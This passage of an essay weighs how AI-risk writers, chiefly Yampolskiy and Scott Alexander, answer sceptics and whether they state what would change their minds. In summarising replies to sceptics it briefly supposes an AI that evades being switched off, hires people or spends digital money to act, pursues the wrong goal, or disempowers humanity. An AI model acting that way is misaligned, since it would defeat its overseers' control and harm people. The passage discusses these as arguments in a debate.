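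Yampolskiy is at his most dismissive with Ceglowski, who gave his objections silly names, such as the arguments from Emus, Einstein's Cat and Gilligan's Island. Yampolskiy says that some of them are too weak to describe and that "the names of arguments hint at their quality". The emu argument refers to 1932, when Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to cull emus and largely failed. Ceglowski uses this joke to object that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee victory. Grace makes a similar point with her example of a Stone Age genius. The objection bears directly on whether AI could disempower humanity.

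In their longer survey, Yampolskiy and Ambartsoumean sort sceptical arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". Under the heading "Crux of Time Illusion", they label the argument about timing an illusion before they describe it. This is close to Bulverism. They also suggest asking doubters to prove that superintelligence could never arise, but a sceptic who only thinks it improbable doesn't have to prove that.

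Both surveys label sceptics' objections, but they also contain real answers to them. Some sceptics say that an AI would have to be conscious to be dangerous, and Yampolskiy replies that the argument doesn't depend on consciousness. Others would simply switch a dangerous AI off, but he points out that this doesn't work well even on computer viruses. Still others say that a machine without a body can't hurt anyone, and he answers that it could hire people or pay for things with digital money. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued that the kind of AI in doomsday stories would be too unstable to become intelligent. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that a machine can be very stable while pursuing the wrong goal. Each reply addresses the sceptic's premise and gives a reason against it. Most are only a sentence or two long, which is enough to answer the objection about consciousness but not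 Pinker's claims about the limits of intelligence.

Yampolskiy also admits that he would benefit if AI safety research flourished. He credits early sceptics with correcting the field's overconfidence, and suggests that juries of scientists from other fields could weigh the evidence. This would suit both sides, since the jurors would have neither careers in AI safety nor shares in AI companies.

Scott Alexander says more about how he might be wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he lists developments that could delay powerful AI, such as a shortage of computing power around 2028 or trouble getting AI to keep learning and remembering. He also allows some chance that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything", partly because people he considers smart, including Narayanan and Kapoor's team, think AI may turn out to be a normal technology. These are reasons for him to change when he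 expects powerful AI to arrive. Someone who warns of catastrophe should be able to give a similar list for the danger itself, including, for instance, how many years of capable agents staying within their instructions would lower her estimate of the risk.
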